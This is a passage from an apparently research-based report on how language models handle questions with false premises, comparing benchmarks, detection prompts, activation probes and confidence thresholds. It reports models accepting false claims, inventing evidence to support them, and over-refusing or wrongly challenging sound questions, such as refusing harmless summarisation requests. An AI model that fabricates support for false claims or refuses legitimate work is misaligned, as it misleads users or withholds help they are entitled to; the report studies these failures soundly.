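| EchoMist | Chatbot logs, social media and GPT-4 | 2,691 queries | 100% contain a false claim |
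| PhantomBench | Invented names put into set questions | 62,411 names | 100% concern something invented |

Guo and colleagues spent more than 180 hours reading over 26,000 conversations to find their real chatbot queries. They estimate that about one in 500 random WildChat conversations is relevant to misinformation. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's 13% also comes from WildChat, but they counted questions instead of conversations and included harmless mistakes. The two figures suggest that few false premises are the kind of harmful myth that EchoMist covers. If only 0.2% of questions had such a premise, the detector from the earlier sections would be worth following only if missing one did at least 125 times as much harm as a false challenge.

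### What a score on a balanced set can hide

On a test set where half the questions have a false premise, a model can score 50% without recognising any, by giving every question the same answer. When Daswani and colleagues asked models whether each question contained a false assumption, Llama-2-70B almost always answered yes and Flan-T5-XXL almost always answered no. With four examples in the prompt, both scored between 48% and 50%. If 13% of questions had false premises, always answering yes would score 13% and always answering no would score 87%.

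Even models without such a strong bias made many errors. GPT-4 correctly judged 60% of the single-fact questions in Syn-QA2 and 67% of those that combined several facts. In Wang and Blanco's tests, OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 correctly judged 81% of FalseQA questions and 75% of (QA)² questions. A program that labeled every CREPE question as free of false premises would also be 75% accurate, so accuracy figures from different sets aren't comparable.

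These scores are for classifying questions, which is a different task from replying to them. When GPT-4 simply answered 100 of the single-fact questions, half of them with false premises, Daswani and colleagues judged 89% of its replies acceptable. They suspect that models get confused when asked a question about another question. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot handles users' false-premise questions should therefore score its ordinary replies.

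Guo and colleagues rate replies to EchoMist from 1, for accepting the false claim, to 5, for correcting it accurately. A reply that questions the claim without debunking it gets a 3, but a yes-or-no score for abstention would give it the same credit as an accurate correction. All 15 models they tested did worse when users took the false claim for granted than when users asked whether it was true.

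### Invented names in PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench is by far the largest of these test sets, with 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented names of events, places and creative works. A program made the terms by blending existing words and substituting the results into real phrases. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". It made the names by attaching a distinctive word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

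The program generated 109,573 candidate names. Jung and Gonen searched for exact matches in Dolma, a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and removed the 28% that appeared there. They also dropped some names that reused the same patterns too often. A name missing from Dolma could still belong to something real, especially since the collection stops in 2023. When they checked 2,260 of the remaining names with a model connected to Google, it flagged 4.6% as real. Removing those names barely changed the results.

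Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, but only six on the full set. These six gave invented content in 16.2% of replies when asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it was. The rate varied much more between models than between question types. Averaged over questions about existence, meaning, date and place, it was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The researchers tested newer models on a smaller sample. The table shows how often five models gave invented content about 1,060 invented terms.

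| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where did it begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in 2026, usually recognised invented terms when asked directly, but still explained the meaning of 42% of them. It did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on three of the four questions, and on all four for invented events, places and works. Developers can't assume a newer model will miss fewer false premises.

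Specialised models aren't reliably better than general ones. The medical model MedGemma invented content about medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it is based on. But another medical model, BioMistral, did worse than its general counterpart (76% against 67%), as did the legal model SaulLM on legal terms (90% against 64%).

These rates may overstate what users of commercial chatbots see, because built-in web search often helps those products abstain, as Jung and Gonen noticed. But a reply that counts as abstaining can still mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found false information in 11. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be documented, then reported a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had not happened as described.

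### Whether models abstain only on invented names

A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on PhantomBench, so Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real names. Some were common (at least 500 appearances in Dolma) and others were rare (15 or fewer). Most models abstained much more on invented names than on common ones. But the three that did best on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common names.

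Rare names are a harder test. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the abstention rate for invented names correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real names, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. A model may therefore score well on PhantomBench partly because it tends to abstain on anything unfamiliar.

Whether that habit is a fault depends on the reply. If a user asks about a rare but real disease, a model can reasonably say it doesn't know the disease, but denying that it exists would be a false challenge and possibly dangerous. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five kinds, such as expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had misspelled something. For the median model, only 9% of abstentions on invented names would need to change kind to match the mix on rare names, compared with 43% to match the mix on common names. A user would therefore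 struggle to tell from the reply whether a name is invented or just obscure.

PhantomBench's headline rate doesn't count how often a model mistakes real things for invented ones. A pharmacy choosing a model would learn more by testing it on both invented drugs and rarely prescribed real ones.

### Benchmarks that mix several reasons to abstain

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues combine 20 datasets, for a total of more than 35,000 questions, but false premises are one of six categories. The false-premise questions come from FalseQA, (QA)² and parts of two other collections. The missing-context category includes unanswerable questions about research papers, although Yu and colleagues found that a quarter of the ones they sampled had a false premise.

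A model grades the replies, and its instructions count a flat refusal as a success on a false-premise question, just like a full correction. The instructions also include whether the question calls for abstention, which could influence the model's verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies.

Across all categories, the best of the 20 models, Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them abstain less often. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of such questions, but a version trained this way abstained on only 46%. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the same kind of training lowered the rate from 71% to 43%.

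*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can represent internally whether a problem is solvable, yet often fail to abstain when it isn't. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also report that models rarely abstained when they shouldn't. They base this on precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, which was close to 1 on most datasets. But precision depends on the mix of questions, as does the share of correct alarms in the first section. A model that abstains on 70% of false-premise questions and 5% of sound ones has a precision of 93% if half the questions have a false premise, but 68% if 13% do.

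People sometimes use AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, to compare how often leading models make things up. It deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, and it doesn't penalize abstaining. But its questions have known answers, so it tests whether a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. A model could do well on it and still accept a false premise, for example by explaining what "entermolecule chemistry" means.

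### Reasoning models and false claims

Reasoning seems to help more when the premise contradicts something the model has learned. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) uses about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, most of them true or false and a few mixed, and turns each into five requests. The first is a neutral question about the claim. The next two are worded as if the claim were true, with increasing confidence. The fourth is a request for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth is a demand for such an article with citations.

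With reasoning turned on, models failed to challenge between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims. These rates are averages over all five kinds of request, including neutral questions, which have no false premise. On the most demanding kind, the failure rate was between 37% and 70%. Many users would not phrase such a demand as a question, so a premise checker that examined only questions would miss it.

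Turning reasoning on usually increased the share of false claims that models challenged. This result seems to conflict with AbstentionBench because the two measure different things. Sathyanathan and colleagues counted a reply to a false claim as correct only if it disagreed, so "I'm not sure" was a failure. They found that reasoning made models take a definite position more often, which helps when a model should say a claim is false but hurts when it should say "I don't know".

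Reasoning didn't prevent models from arguing for a false claim. The researchers read 240 replies in which two models had supported one. In 43% of these replies, the models chose or misrepresented evidence to fit the claim. In about 12%, they invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

Unlike PhantomBench, this study also measured how models treated true claims. Turning on reasoning raised the share of false claims that Qwen 3 8B correctly rejected from 54.7% to 67.2%, but lowered the share of true claims it supported from 76.8% to 69.8%. Some of its improvement on false claims may therefore come from disagreeing more often.

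### Adjusting a score to a real frequency

If a benchmark reports separate scores for false-premise and sound questions, a developer can work out the score for any mix. Let π be the frequency of false-premise questions in actual use. Then

adjusted score = π × (score on false-premise questions) + (1 − π) × (score on sound questions).

The table applies this to results from Sathyanathan and colleagues, with false claims standing in for false-premise questions and true claims for sound ones.

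| Model | True claims | False claims | Score if 50% are false | Score if 13% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 74.1% | 68.3% | 71.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off | 80.0% | 59.7% | 69.9% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning on | 69.8% | 67.2% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning off | 76.8% | 54.7% | 65.8% | 73.9% |

GPT-5 Mini beats Qwen 3 32B on a test set where half the claims are false, but loses by 4 points when 13% are false. The two models tie when about 41% are false. For Qwen 3 8B, the same drop from half to 13% reverses whether reasoning should be turned on.

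These scores weight both kinds of error equally. At a frequency of 13%, GPT-5 Mini would still be the better choice if an error on a false claim did more than about 4.6 times as much harm as an error on a true one. The comparison is only approximate for real users because their sound questions may be easier than these claims. Also, a noncommittal reply to a true claim counts as an error here, though it is not quite the same as wrongly challenging the claim.

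Adjustment can also make an alarming result look less serious. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets developers build into their apps. The model confidently made up answers to 69.1% of false-premise questions but refused only 0.7% of answerable ones. Three other small models made up answers to 7.3% to 26.4% of the same false-premise questions.

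Suppose 130 of 1,000 questions have a false premise. At these rates, Apple's model would miss about 90 of them and refuse about 6 sound questions. The detector from the earlier sections would miss 26 but wrongly flag 174 sound questions. The detector would be the better choice only if missing a false premise did at least 2.6 times as much harm as wrongly challenging a sound question. This calculation covers only these two errors. Apple's model was confidently wrong on 67.9% of ordinary factual questions, which would affect far more users than its failures on false premises.

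The result also depends on the task. Apple's model refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text, while the other three refused none. A developer who used the 0.7% figure for an app that summarises emails would greatly underestimate how often the app refuses reasonable requests.

A benchmark with only false-premise questions, such as PhantomBench, can't supply an adjusted score on its own because the score also requires a rate measured on sound questions. A developer could take that rate from another benchmark, but its sound questions may cover easier subjects or use different wording. Sound questions from the deployment itself are a better source.

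The developer will need many sound questions. At a false-premise frequency of 13%, sound questions carry 6.7 times as much weight in the adjusted score as false-premise questions, so errors in measuring them matter more. The 0.7% refusal rate for Apple's model comes from one refusal in 150 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0% to 2%. At that frequency, the interval corresponds to between 0 and about 17 refusals of sound questions per 1,000 questions. A test set that is half false-premise questions therefore includes too few sound ones, unless missing a false premise is a much worse error than refusing a sound question.

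## Experiments on telling false premises from sound ones

A method for catching false premises is useful only if it leaves most sound questions alone, so Wang and colleagues ran each method on both kinds of question. Their four test sets were CREPE (Reddit questions), (QA)² (Google queries), Syn-QA² (questions with swapped names) and Cancer-Myth (patients' questions about cancer). They tested Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash and small open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. When 13% of questions had false premises, the share they estimated for ChatGPT questions, plain answering performed best, but some methods came much closer to it than others.

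### The methods and the scoring

In plain answering, the model gets the question with no mention of premises. One alternative adds an instruction to look for errors first. In another, called FP Identification, the model first answers whether the question contains a false assumption. If it answers yes, it gets a second prompt that states this as fact and instructs it to explain what is wrong. A mistaken "yes" therefore almost guarantees that the model will challenge a sound premise.

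Three other methods break a question into its premises, check them, and write a reply based on the results. Wang and Blanco, who devised one of these methods as well as FP Identification, count a question as sound only if every premise passes. Their prompts extract an average of 4.7 premises per question, so a checker that wrongly rejects 1% of true premises would flag about 5% of sound questions, assuming its errors are independent.

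Wang and colleagues also tuned prompts automatically for Gemini 3 Flash and one Gemma model. In this procedure, a language model reads a prompt's failures and rewrites the prompt, and the best versions go on to the next round. They tuned one prompt only on false-premise questions and another on both false-premise and sound-premise questions.

Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-7B further on example questions and answers. For the cancer version, every cancer question in the training data had a false premise, and the sound questions came from a different dataset. This model disputed every sound cancer question in the test, probably because it had learned to treat the subject of cancer as a sign of a false premise. The CREPE version was trained on sound and false-premise questions from the same forum, but it still did slightly worse than the original model on both kinds.

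Gemini 3 Flash graded all the replies from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, a reply earns 5 for a clear and accurate correction and 1 for accepting or ignoring the premise. On a sound question, it earns 5 for answering without raising doubts and 1 for claiming the premise is false. The second scale doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so a confident wrong answer to a sound question can also earn 5. That scale favours plain answering, which rarely raises doubts.

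To check Gemini's grading, three graduate students scored 150 replies from the three general test sets. Gemini's scores were at least as close to the average of any two students' scores as the third student's were. Nobody checked its grading of the cancer replies. Gemini also graded its own replies and guided the prompt tuning, so the tuned prompts may be partly fitted to how Gemini grades.

### How common false premises must be for a method to pay

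Suppose a method raises the share of top-scoring replies by *G* percentage points on false-premise questions and lowers it by *L* points on sound ones. If false premises have frequency π, the overall change is π*G* − (1 − π)*L*. With equally serious errors, the method is therefore worth using only when

π > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

On CREPE, Gemini 3 Flash without retrieved documents earned the top score on 70% of false-premise questions and 100% of sound ones when it simply answered. With FP Identification, it earned the top score on 81% and 37%. The method gains 11 points on false-premise questions and loses 63 on sound ones, so it raises the overall share of top scores only if more than 63/74, or 85%, of questions have a false premise. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question scored 81% and 86%. It loses only 14 points on sound questions for the same gain, which lowers the threshold to 56%.

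The table gives the same calculation for other methods and for Cancer-Myth. Each pair shows the percentage of top scores on false-premise questions, then on sound ones.

| Method (Gemini 3 Flash, no retrieval) | CREPE | Pays above | Cancer-Myth | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 70 / 100 | – | 29 / 100 | – |
| Instruction to look for errors | 56 / 82 | never | 54 / 55 | 64% |
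| FP Identification | 81 / 37 | 85% | 92 / 5 | 60% |
| Extract and check each premise | 70 / 93 | never | 57 / 63 | 57% |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 81 / 78 | 67% | 97 / 21 | 54% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 81 / 86 | 56% | 50 / 96 | 16% |

None of these methods is worth using when 13% of questions have false premises, if the errors are equally serious. The small models did even worse with FP Identification on CREPE. For that method to be worth using, the share of questions with false premises must be above 86% for Llama 3 8B, 92% for OLMo 3 7B and 94% for Gemma. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method made no difference to either score without retrieved documents.

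The cutoff for a good reply also matters. A score of 4 on a sound question means the reply contained a minor unnecessary qualification, which most users would hardly notice. If a 4 also counts as a success, the threshold above which the prompt tuned on both kinds is worth using falls from 56% to 48% on CREPE but stays at 84% on FP Identification.

The scores were closest on Cancer-Myth. Plain answering and the prompt tuned on both kinds of question each average 4.65 on Gemini's 1-to-5 scale, across the four amounts of evidence that Wang and colleagues tried and weighted for a false-premise frequency of 13%. On these figures, a developer who thinks missing a false premise about cancer is even slightly worse than challenging a sound one should prefer the tuned prompt.

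However, the way the cancer questions were chosen makes plain answering look worse than it would with ordinary patients. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 994 common myths and had language models write patients' questions around them. They kept questions that a model answered without noticing the false premise, and physicians then removed the flawed ones, which left 585. In one question, a 70-year-old woman has advanced lymphoma, her companions have told her there will be no treatment, and her child asks what to expect. The premise is false because advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable.

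No model in the original tests fully corrected more than 30% of these premises. The later version of *Cancer-Myth* reports a maximum of 43% for models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The set excludes questions that models handled well, so a method that challenges premises more often has more room to improve here than it would on unselected questions. In a real cancer service, false premises would therefore probably have to appear in more than 16% of questions for the tuned prompt to be worth using.

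The CREPE figures may also overstate how well methods that often challenge premises perform. Wang and colleagues left out questions with conflicting labels. Real users ask such unclear questions too, and a method that already challenges too often could easily do worse on them.

### Why fact-checkers reject true premises

To find out why the methods fail, Wang and colleagues tested the checkers on premises whose truth was already known. Across all models and amounts of evidence, the checkers rejected 58% to 93% of the true premises. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the better checkers, rejected 67% of the true premises about cancer when it had no outside sources. A version of Llama 3 trained for medicine rejected at least 67% of true premises, and MiniCheck, a model built for fact-checking, rejected about 90%.

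The same checkers caught nearly all the false premises, but that alone doesn't show they can tell false premises from true ones. OLMo 3 7B, given no evidence, rejected all 100 false premises and 83% of the true ones. A rejection from that model has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of the premise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they can't prove. The same confusion of unverifiable premises with false ones inflates some estimates of how common false premises are. Reasoning before judging didn't help Gemini, which rejected 78% of true cancer premises when it reasoned first, up from 67%.

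Missing context may explain some of the rejections. In one sound question, the asker's pregnant wife has breast cancer and her oncologist has strongly recommended ending the pregnancy, so the couple are looking for a surrogacy agency. Wang and colleagues recorded the premise as a general claim that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy for breast cancer treatment. Their prompt gives the checker this premise and any evidence, but not the question. A checker could reasonably reject the general claim even though this patient's oncologist did recommend ending the pregnancy. Including the whole question in the prompt would test this explanation.

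Extracting and checking premises failed on CREPE for a different reason. With this method, Gemini seriously disputed only about 4% of sound questions, but it corrected no more false premises than it did with plain answering. Many forum questions contain no false statement for a checker to find. Wang and Blanco give the example "Why can bald people grow beards?" Bald people can grow beards, but the question rests on the unstated belief that head hair and facial hair are the same. A program that checks only what the question states will miss this mistake.

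### What confidence and internal activations reveal

Prompting a model to challenge false premises works only if the model can tell which premises are false. Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, measuring how well different signals separate 500 false-premise questions from 500 sound ones, all from CREPE. Some signals come from the model's output, such as its confidence in its answer or its reply when asked whether the premise is false, and others come from a probe.

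A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing the text. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers run the question through the model once, without generating a reply, and save the activations at the last token of the prompt. They then fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum predicts whether the question is answerable. They keep these weights fixed when they test the probe on other kinds of question.

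An even simpler probe averages the activations for each kind of question and draws a line between the two averages. A new question's position along that line is its score. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that this method generalized to new datasets better than the other methods, although the best of those did slightly better on the dataset it was trained on. Shifting a model's activations along the line also made the model abstain.

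| Signal on CREPE | AUROC across Wagner's five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Model asked whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model asked whether its own answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Model asked whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question, without the model | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on other unanswerable questions | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE, logistic regression | 0.69–0.73 |
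| Probe trained on CREPE, difference of averages | 0.74–0.78 |

A model's confidence in its answer is nearly useless for detecting false premises, because the models answer false-premise questions as fluently as sound ones. Asking a model directly whether a question has a false premise helps a little, but the models still tend to rate false-premise questions as sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average 93% probability of having no false premise, and gave false-premise questions 84%. These weak signals explain why a prompt that asks for more scrutiny produces more challenges to sound questions. The prompt makes the model challenge more questions overall, but gives it little new information about which ones have false premises.

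Probes often look much better than this in other tests. The AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 mentioned earlier came from SelfAware, a benchmark that combines factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. The two kinds differ so much in vocabulary that a classifier given only the question's words, with no language model, reached 0.87. A similar classifier reached 0.59 on CREPE, where the questions with false premises and those with sound ones come from the same forum. *Knowing When Not to Answer* also found that wording alone separates the questions in benchmarks of known unknowns, though its probes beat a word-based classifier by a wide margin on mathematics and reading comprehension.

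Wording doesn't fully explain the results, because the probe that Wagner trained on SelfAware also worked moderately well on CREPE. It also scored 0.76 on questions about invented countries, which share no vocabulary with SelfAware's philosophical questions, though Wagner ran this test on only one model, with 2 billion parameters.

Confidence separated false premises from sound ones very well on the invented countries, with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model was less confident about names it recognised as fictional. A developer who tests confidence only on obviously made-up names could conclude that it detects false premises, then find that it fails on muddled questions about real things, which account for most of the false premises in CREPE.

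A probe may also add little where the output already gives a strong signal. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added internal activations to a predictor that used everything measurable from the output. On a task where the labels depend on whether an identifier exists in a fixed database, this raised the AUROC by at most 0.004, since the output-based predictor was already close to perfect. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06 for the two models tested. Neither task involved false premises like CREPE's, where the output signals are much weaker and a probe has more room to improve on them.

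### Using a probe to decide when to challenge

Wagner then tested whether a probe could make a chatbot's challenges more selective, using 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE, none of which were in the probe's training data. Llama-3.1-8B explicitly disputed none of the false premises when given an ordinary prompt. When instructed to briefly point out any false assumption instead of answering, it disputed 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions, as noted earlier. In response to one sound question, it wrote that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

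The probe-routed version used the challenging prompt for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspect, and the ordinary prompt for the rest. To check that any benefit came from the probe and not just from challenging less often, Wagner compared this version with one that used the challenging prompt for a random 35% of questions.

| Policy | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises disputed | Llama-3.1-8B: sound questions disputed | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises disputed | Qwen2.5-7B: sound questions disputed |
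|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt for all | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Challenging prompt for all | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Challenging prompt for a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Challenging prompt for the probe's 35% | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Without the probe, Qwen2.5-7B challenged sound questions slightly more often than questions with false premises, so a challenge did not indicate a false premise. With the probe, it was about two and a half times as likely to challenge a question with a false premise as a sound one. For Llama, the probe raised that ratio from 1.3 to 3.

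Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of Llama's challenges, but that overstates the gain if precision means the share of challenges that are correct. On the test questions, half of which had a false premise, that share rose from 56% to 75%. If 13% of questions had a false premise, the probe would nearly double the share, from 16% to 31%, but about two in three challenges would still be wrong.

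A user also needs the correction to be accurate. Wagner had a separate language model compare the explicit challenges with CREPE's reference corrections. When every question got the challenging prompt, it judged 53% of Llama's explicit challenges correct. If the same proportion held for the probe-routed version, about 22% of false premises would receive a clear and correct challenge. The true figure may be higher, because the comparison can reject a correct reply that is worded differently. But some of the rejected corrections were new false claims, stated confidently.

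A developer needs access to a model's activations to use such a probe. Developers can get these from open models, but companies that sell access to their models through an interface generally don't provide them. A developer who relies on a commercial model could run a small open model alongside it and use the small model's probe score to choose the prompt. Wagner didn't test whether a score from one model works for another.

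### Separate thresholds and guaranteed limits

Wagner's results also show why a system may need two thresholds. On SelfAware, the models' confidence was higher for correct answers but nearly the same for wrong answers and unanswerable questions. The probe's score was high for answerable questions, whether or not the model got them right, and low for unanswerable ones. A system that answers only when both scores are above their thresholds can screen out both wrong answers and unanswerable questions.

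In the earlier example with Llama-3.1-8B, this rule kept more than twice as many correct answers as a confidence threshold alone. The results for the other models were less clear. The two thresholds together met Wagner's limits on both kinds of failure on only two of the five models, as did a trained formula that combined the scores. A threshold on the probe's score alone met them on three models. A threshold on confidence alone also met them on three, but it kept few correct answers.

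Wagner writes that using both thresholds was the only policy to pass on the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. In the detailed results, however, the probe's threshold also passed by itself, keeping 6 of 17 correct answers, while the pair kept 8. Because these counts are so small, showing why the system abstained is a stronger reason to use two thresholds than keeping more answers.

For CREPE, Wagner tried to guarantee a limit only on missed false premises. The system had to answer no more than 15% of false-premise questions, with 95% confidence. Wagner chose the threshold on one set of questions and tested it unchanged on another set, which included 77 with false premises. Qwen2.5-7B answered 5 of the 77, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, and it passed. Qwen2.5-14B answered 8, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, and it failed.

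The other four models passed, but on a final set of questions they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound ones. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 questions have a false premise and that Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best result of the four, performs as it did on that final set. It would withhold answers to about 120 of the 130 false-premise questions, but also to about 650 of the 870 sound ones. This is better than answering every question only if answering a false-premise question is more than about 5.4 times as bad as withholding the answer to a sound one.

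When a model withholds an answer, the developer could pass the question to a person or to a slower system that searches for evidence instead of refusing it, so that each withheld answer does less harm. The guarantee applies only to questions like those in the test, which were all short English questions from one forum. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on random divisions of the data, the four models passed only about half the time. A team that tried several divisions and reported the one that passed would no longer have a valid guarantee.

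### Whether stronger models and web search weaken the trade-off

Some larger models can improve on one kind of question while losing little or no accuracy on the other. In the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, turning on reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 83% on true claims and from 72% to 73% on false ones. The open model GPT-OSS 20B also improved on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5 points on false claims and lost 1 on true ones, so reasoning improves its overall accuracy when more than about 16% of claims are false. That threshold is 4% for GPT-5 Mini, which gained the same amount and lost only 0.2 points, and 36% for the small Qwen 3 8B.

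These figures come from a different task, in which a noncommittal reply to a true claim counts as an error. They still show that catching more false claims need not mean rejecting many more true ones. They also contrast with the result for Gemini 3 Flash, which judged cancer premises worse after reasoning. One possible reason is that the checker had to label an isolated premise true or false, whereas these models could explain their answers in a full reply.

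Web search helped in some of Wang and colleagues' tests. With plain answering on Syn-QA², it raised Gemini's share of top scores on false-premise questions from 76% to 89%, while outright false challenges stayed at 8%. It made no difference to plain answering on CREPE or Cancer-Myth. A search can easily show whether two named actors are related, but it is less likely to show that a question rests on a muddled idea of cause and effect.

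On Cancer-Myth, search also improved the most suspicious prompt, which was tuned only on false premises. Its share of top scores on sound questions rose from 21% to 62%, and it lost only 6 points on false-premise questions. With search, the prompt is worth using once 38% of questions have false premises, down from 54%.

With FP Identification, however, search had opposite effects on two test sets. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini challenged far fewer questions, scoring 28% on those with false premises and 99% on sound ones, close to its scores for plain answering. On CREPE, it challenged even more questions than before, and its score on sound ones fell from 37% to 21%. A developer who adds web search to such a method therefore needs to measure both error rates again.

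The quality of the evidence matters too. When Wang and Blanco asked GPT-4o whether questions in (QA)² had false assumptions, it was right 72% of the time without evidence, 76% with passages from an automatic search and 86% with evidence written by people. Passages that the model generated itself lowered its accuracy to 67%. On the same test set, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the full text of the web page linked to each question. With that text, a method that lists the premises and writes feedback on them before answering raised the model's score on false-premise questions from 85% to 92%, but lowered its score on sound ones from 99% to 96%. The method therefore improves overall accuracy if more than 30% of questions have false premises, a much lower threshold than for any method in the CREPE column. However, real users' questions don't come with a suitable page.

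Making better use of a model's own activations may also help. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly a model favours starting its reply with an answer or with a phrase such as "I don't know". In ten models, they traced this preference to typically about 5% of the components. Those in earlier layers tended to raise the preference for answering, and those in later layers lowered it, often by too little to change the outcome. On average, the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

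A small classifier that used only these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did when following its own preference, and it abstained wrongly 2.5 times less often. This is more encouraging than a rise in abstention alone, because answering when it should abstain and abstaining when it should answer are both errors that matter. The gains also held for larger models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. But the questions either had no definite answer or lacked necessary information, so the classifier may do less well on questions like those in CREPE.

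Evidence on the leading commercial models is more limited. In BullshitBench v2, published by the model-comparison site Arena, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of 100 nonsense questions that used real technical terms, GPT-5.4 rejected 48%, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the replies. These differences are far larger than any that prompting produced on CREPE, which suggests that training can make a model much more willing to challenge a question. But Arena does not describe any sound questions in the test. A model could also score 91% by rejecting any question full of unfamiliar jargon, and ruling that out would require sound questions that are equally technical.

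## Whether models follow a stated confidence threshold

The simplest way for a developer to make a model apply a confidence threshold is to state it in the prompt, for example by instructing the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. In recent experiments, models usually abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but the threshold they actually applied was often quite different from the stated one. Nearly all the test questions were hard or lacked information, so the results are weak evidence about how models handle false premises.

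### Where models stop answering by default

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. Every question had a correct answer among the options. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to pick an answer. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice and rescaled these probabilities, using separate questions, to match how often the model was right. "Confidence" below means this rescaled figure.
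2. The model could also abstain. The prompt gave no numerical threshold, but it urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option.
3. The researchers changed the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to test whether confidence causes abstention.
4. The prompt stated a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

Data from the second phase were used to estimate the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For Gemma this was about 38%, so it usually answered even when its answer was more likely wrong than right.

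| Model | Abstained with no stated threshold | Default abstention point | Weight on its own confidence | Rise in stated threshold that takes abstention from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 0.66 | 46 points |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 1.49 | 81 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 1.05 | 109 points |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 1.80 | 86 points |

The 77% figure for GPT-4o is doubtful, because the coefficients Kumaran and colleagues report for confidence alone give 56%. The warning in the prompt probably raised all four figures. Even with that warning, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers excluded it.

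Abstaining more did not make the remaining answers much more accurate. GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. Confidence predicted correctness only moderately well. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was between 63% and 75%, depending on the model.

### What happens when the prompt states a number

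The last two columns of the table describe the fourth phase. At the correct weight of 1, one extra point of confidence offsets one extra point of stated threshold. Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight, and GPT-4o gave its own too much.

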